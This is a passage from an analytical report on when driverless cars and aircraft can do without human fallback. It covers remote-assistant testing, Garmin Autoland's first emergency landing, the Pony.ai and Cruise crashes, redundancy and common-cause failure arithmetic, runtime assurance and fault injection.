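| Independent reporting | Investigators with access to the company's logs, and published error rates | Partly covered: California's police notices, and Britain's inspectors once in place |

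The existing rules are strongest where a company can comply by writing a description, and weakest where someone would have to measure how well staff perform. For example, a company could accurately describe its backup network without mentioning that it shares a mobile phone mast with the main one. Switching off one network in front of an examiner would quickly reveal this.

Recent practice deserves more attention than it gets. California has no rule for remote staff like the 90-day landing rule for pilots. An assistant who qualifies in May to answer questions about flooded roads might not receive a real one until January. Mixing old images into his normal queue, without telling him which questions are tests, would keep him in practice and measure his accuracy. The software would have to prevent test answers from reaching a moving car.

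Measuring rare errors takes many questions but little of each assistant's time. To show with 95 percent confidence that assistants get fewer than one in 1,000 school bus questions wrong, a company would need about 3,000 test answers without a mistake. Split among 70 assistants, that is about 43 questions each, or about 21 minutes per person at half a minute per question.

The result would describe the group, however, so one careless assistant could go unnoticed among 69 good ones. Forty-three correct answers from one person show only that he errs less than about 7 percent of the time. The company therefore can't rely on a single assistant's answer, even if he is certified, when a mistake could kill a child. It would need another safeguard, such as a second assistant's opinion.

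The latency test should also measure the full time from a car's request for help to the operator's response. A company may truthfully report a network delay of 150 milliseconds while a car waits two minutes in the queue, and the drivers behind it are held up for the whole wait. For remote driving, the examiner should check the connection at its worst moments, because a connection that is fast 99 percent of the time is still slow for an average of 36 seconds per hour.

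Surge tests are the most expensive item, and a small company might reasonably object to them, so the DMV could scale them to fleet size. A company with 20 cars poses little risk of jamming a city's traffic and could run a desktop exercise. A company with 1,000 cars should have to show that it can handle requests from several hundred of them at once, and repeat the test whenever its fleet grows by, say, a quarter.

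Companies will probably resist publishing their assistants' error rates on the test. They kept the number of interventions secret when Senator Markey asked for it, and they may have good commercial reasons for that, but an error rate reveals much less. If a company publishes that its assistants got four in 10,000 test questions wrong, its competitors can't work out how many requests its cars send. The regulator needs the number of requests to estimate the total risk, but companies could share it with the regulator in confidence.

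## Reaching a safe state without a human: Garmin Autoland, Cruise and Pony.ai

Even a well-tested remote assistant can't help a car that has lost its data link, or a light aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. The automation then has to reach a safe state by itself. Autoland, made by the American cockpit electronics company Garmin, does this for small aircraft, and it completed its first landing in a real emergency in December 2025. Two driverless cars did worse than this. One, run by the start-up Pony.ai, hit a street sign after its driving software shut down, and the other, run by Cruise, dragged an injured woman along the road while trying to pull over.

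### How Autoland gets an aircraft down

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start itself if the cabin loses pressure, if the pilot does nothing for a long time, or if the autopilot has had to step in and hold an erratically flown aircraft level. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describe what follows:

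1. The system waits up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic activation, so that someone can cancel it. A pilot can also switch it off at any later point.
2. It sends an emergency transponder code and a mayday call, then flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless the ground is close. This gives controllers time to move other traffic.
3. It chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within range of the remaining fuel if that is less. It compares runways, wind and weather, prefers airports with a control tower, and considers only those with a published satellite-navigation approach.
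4. It announces by radio that the pilot is incapacitated, and gives the airport, the runway and the minutes to landing. Screens and spoken messages keep the passengers informed.
5. It descends to the start of the final approach, circling there if it is too high, and follows a satellite-guided path to the runway.
6. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some models, shuts down the engine. It then warns other aircraft by radio that the runway is blocked.

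Autoland also uses a radar altimeter for the last few feet of the descent, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Garmin first tried satellite positioning alone, but the results varied with the day's signal, according to Twin & Turbine (2019). The company had made 800 test flights by the spring of 2019, and the FAA certified the system in May 2020.

Autoland can't detect other aircraft and doesn't follow controllers' instructions. It may land against the flow of traffic, and it won't break off the landing if something is on the runway. Older versions of the software may choose a closed runway. These would be serious defects in a pilot, but they are acceptable when the alternative is an aircraft that keeps flying until it runs out of fuel.

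### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The loss of pressure triggered an automatic emergency descent and then Autoland, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes a statement about the flight by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

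The system announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but neither pilot was incapacitated. Buffalo River said the wording was automatic and the crew had deliberately left Autoland on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They watched the system and were ready to take over.

The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that Autoland had activated (ABC News, 2025). Autoland may have contributed to the loss of communication, because it switches the occupants' microphone to the emergency frequency. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the crew flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to breathe without a pressurised cabin.

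The landing showed that the whole sequence can work outside a test programme. It is weaker evidence that Autoland can replace a pilot, because two healthy pilots were supervising it and could have taken over. A single success is also consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as low as 5 percent.

More evidence will come slowly because real-world activations are rare. More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one. That count omits at least one partial activation, described in *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). In September 2024 an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas, and the pilot said the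 impact had triggered Autoland. The aircraft's maintenance computer recorded two activations of ten seconds each, and the pilot landed normally.

### Why this does not settle the matter for airliners

Regulators certify Autoland for one aircraft type at a time. The most recent is the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop (Daleo, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*). The approval covers emergencies only. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2021) warns that the system needs working Garmin electronics and a working autopilot, and may fail if the aircraft has a mechanical fault or no fuel. If the aircraft loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and doesn't try to land until the signal returns.

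Autoland therefore takes over when the pilot has failed but the aircraft still works. It would have been little help on Air France 447, which had lost its autopilot. An airliner with no human fallback would have to cope with both kinds of failure, sometimes together.

A system approved only for emergencies can also be worthwhile with a modest success rate. If a lone pilot collapses, the flight would otherwise crash, so a system that lands safely nine times in ten would save most such flights. It would be far too dangerous for airlines to use for every landing. A Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine automatic landings "would be much tougher to have certified".

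Airlines that left only one pilot awake during cruise flight would need something in between. In the earlier example of such a fleet, the fallback would have to fail no more than about once in 450 incapacitations. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,350 realistic trials without a failure.

Many airliners can land automatically, but their pilots have to choose the airport, set up the approach and monitor the landing. Airbus has flight-tested a system that would choose a diversion airport and use cameras to find the runway. According to Aviation Week's *Airbus Adds Autonomous Emergency Diversion Capability In Flight Tests*, the challenge is to make it work for airlines worldwide.

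An airliner may also need the long runways of a busy airport, whereas Autoland usually avoids airports with more than 15 million passengers a year. Researchers in SOLO, an Airbus-led European project on one-pilot airliners, have studied how controllers would handle such a landing. IFATCA reports that current technology can't guarantee that an aircraft will detect an obstacle on the runway and climb away, so controllers would have to clear the runway early. In German simulations, the runway was closed when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and Spanish researchers suggested closing it at 50. At an average of 200 knots, a busy runway would be closed for about 8 or 15 minutes, respectively. The project's advisers had no firm answer on who would be responsible for keeping other aircraft clear.

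### Pony.ai: a false alarm that switched off the driving

On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car was driving in Fremont, California, in what NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) calls "driverless autonomous mode". It had just turned right when its automated driving system shut down. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a small street sign on the median, but nobody was hurt.

The cause, according to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), was a diagnostic check that wrongly treated a harmless rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location data and shut the whole system down. Computers store most decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so two calculations of the same position can differ very slightly.

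The car's location was correct, and only the check was wrong. A worse weakness was that the system disengaged with no fallback of any kind. The company's report mentions no backup taking over the steering or brakes, and it attributes the collision to the car's momentum. A driver in the seat would have had less time than the 2.72 seconds that people took on average in takeover experiments.

The company corrected the code the same evening. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit that December, and NHTSA called the repair of the three affected cars the "first recall of an automated driving system", Reuters reported.

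Correcting one faulty check doesn't remove the danger, because engineers can't eliminate false alarms. If a hypothetical check ran ten times a second and was wrong once in a billion runs, one car would have a false alarm about every 28,000 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have one about every three days. Each false alarm should lead to a controlled stop or a handover to a second computer.

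### Cruise: a car that should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

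After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether the car would pull over or stay where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In the collision that prompted the recall, the software classed a frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over.

The car had also lost track of the woman. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found that she had dropped out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi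 struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, so pulling over could have achieved very little. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian* notes that the car eventually stopped because the woman's body caused a wheel-speed fault, not because the software had recognised a person.

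Specialists disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid the impact, but its software couldn't recognise that a pedestrian was about to be hit in the next lane.

The dragging was avoidable. The same paper points out that Cruise could have made the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The confirmation had to come first because a car travels 20 feet in a few seconds, which is too little time for a remote assistant to intervene. Remote assistants are well suited to this task because a stationary car can usually wait for an answer.

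Pulling over is meant to reduce risk, but doing it safely requires accurate information about the car's surroundings, and a car often needs to pull over just after its software has failed to interpret them. Suppose a car stopped in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury before help arrives, and that moving with a person underneath would certainly cause one. Even if pulling over were otherwise perfectly safe, it would reduce the risk only if the chance that someone was under the car was below 1 in 1,000. If the software had just lost track of a pedestrian, its data couldn't justify an estimate that low.

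Cruise estimated that this flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, it would have caused about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 270 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by September 2026. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary.

### Spare parts and shared causes

A vehicle without a human fallback needs a second way of doing everything essential. It needs sensors that work on different principles, such as cameras and radar, because glare that blinds a camera may not affect radar. It also needs a second computer, a battery on a separate circuit, a second set of brakes that can stop the vehicle on its own, and a second steering motor.

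Comparing two copies of a part can show that one is wrong, but not which one. The revised MCAS on the 737 MAX switches off when its two sensors disagree, which is reasonable because pilots can fly without it. A driverless car can't switch off its driving in the same way, so it needs a third source to settle the disagreement or a response that is safe whichever copy is right.

A monitor also has to detect the fault. It should have its own processor, power supply and data, so that the same fault can't disable it. When it detects a fault, the backup should take control before the main system releases it.

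Common-cause failures make duplication much less effective. The table shows how often all the backups would fail if a main system failed once in 10,000 hours and each backup channel failed one time in 1,000 when needed.

| Backup | Chance that all channels fail |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, no shared cause | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, 5% of each one's failures shared | About 1 in 20,000 |
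| Three channels, 5% of each one's failures shared by all | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two channels, 0.5% of each one's failures shared | About 1 in 170,000 |

The third row comes from adding the shared failures to the coincidences:

0.05 × 10<sup>-3</sup> + (0.95 × 10<sup>-3</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

If their failures had no shared cause, the main system and both backups would all fail at a rate of 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour, a tenth of the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. If 5 percent of failures had a shared cause, the rate would be about 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, five times the limit. A third channel then barely helps, so an engineer would do better to look for what the first two have in common, such as faulty code or a map they both rely on. If Pony.ai had fitted a second computer with the same check and the same data, that computer would probably have shut down too.

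### A simple controller behind a complex one

Modern driving software is too complicated for engineers to prove safe in every situation. Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof by pairing the complex software with a simple controller that they can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in 2001. In a car, it could work like this:

1. The complex software proposes its next movement.
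2. A monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the car safely after that movement.
3. If it could, the car carries out the proposal.
4. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and braking at a rate *a*, needs a clear distance of

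*vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a*

At 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 36 metres. If a failed sensor reduces the distance the car can see to 20 metres, the same formula gives a top speed of 10.8 metres per second (24 mph). The car can then slow to that speed and carry on instead of stopping where it is.

F-16 fighters have used a similar method since 2014, except that the computer takes over from a human pilot instead of from complex software. When the computer predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out.

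Runtime assurance is limited by the information its monitor receives. If a monitor in the Cruise car had taken its list of obstacles from the software that lost track of the woman, it would have found the road ahead clear. The monitor would have needed its own sensors, or a rule that didn't depend on tracking, such as keeping the car still after any contact until somebody had confirmed that nobody was trapped.

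The method also suits cars better than aircraft. Engineers can fairly easily write and verify a controller that brakes a car to a halt, but a backup that has to find an airport and land is itself a complex system.

### More than one way to stop

A single emergency response can't suit every failure, so the vehicle needs several, matched to which of its systems still work. Each response creates some risk of its own.

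| Situation | Response | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| A spare part has failed, but the car can drive normally | Finish the trip or return to the depot at reduced speed | A second failure on the way |
| The car can still see well enough to change lanes | Pull on to a shoulder or into a side street | Hitting something unseen |
| The car can brake and steer but sees poorly | Slow to a stop in its lane with hazard lights on | A crash from behind |
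| The car may have hit a person | Stay still and call for help | A blocked lane, or a second crash |

Even the last row needs exceptions, for instance on a railway crossing. The software should also choose again if the situation changes. For example, a car that has begun to pull over should stop at once if its wheels meet unexpected resistance.

Aircraft have a similar range of responses, from continuing to the destination to landing at the nearest usable runway. Some light aircraft also carry a parachute for the whole airframe.

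### What would justify removing the human

Before removing human fallback, a company should list the foreseeable failures, including combinations of failures and the loss of its remote staff, and identify the response to each and the hazards of that response. Cruise had planned for collisions, but its choice of response depended on the software correctly judging where the impact was.

The test should then include switching off sensors and data links in awkward places, such as a tunnel or a busy junction, and recording where the vehicle ends up. For an aircraft, it should include a loss of satellite navigation that lasts until touchdown. Autoland would fail because it doesn't try to land without the signal.

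Fault injection, in which testers deliberately break parts or feed in false data, is particularly useful because testers don't have to predict what would originally cause a fault. Pony.ai's engineers could have triggered a false location alarm in a moving car on a test track and seen that nothing took over, without having to imagine a rounding error. Cruise's engineers could have put a dummy under a car and given the software the wrong point of impact.

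The company can then use service data to find what the tests missed, provided that it records partial and false activations as well as successes, and the miles or hours over which they occurred. But service data alone isn't enough to show that the system is safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that a dangerous manoeuvre occurs less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. Waymo had not driven that far by September 2026, and a major software change makes earlier miles less relevant.

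### Situations that nobody foresaw

The best argument for keeping a human is that tests can't cover events nobody has thought of. In January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. Autoland chooses only among airports, so it would not have considered the river. Engineers could now program an aircraft to consider landing on a river, but they would be copying a human decision.

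However, human judgement in strange situations is unreliable. Sullenberger ditched safely with about three and a half minutes to act, but the crew of Air France 447 had longer and working engines, and still crashed. As with the 737 MAX, a safety case can't depend on an unusually good crew.

A planned response can also work for an unforeseen problem. Nobody predicted Pony.ai's rounding error, but the car only needed to brake. Cruise's car was in an unusual situation and only needed to stay still. On city streets, stopping and waiting is safe often enough that a company with the evidence above could reasonably stop relying on people for the immediate response. Remote staff would still decide how to get the car moving again.

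The objection is stronger for aircraft, because they cannot stop in flight and the choice of where to land may decide who survives. Automation should at least keep the aircraft stable long enough for a person to think. The Colorado crew heard Autoland announce a landing in 19 minutes, which gave them time to check its choice of airport, watch the approach and switch the system off if they disagreed.
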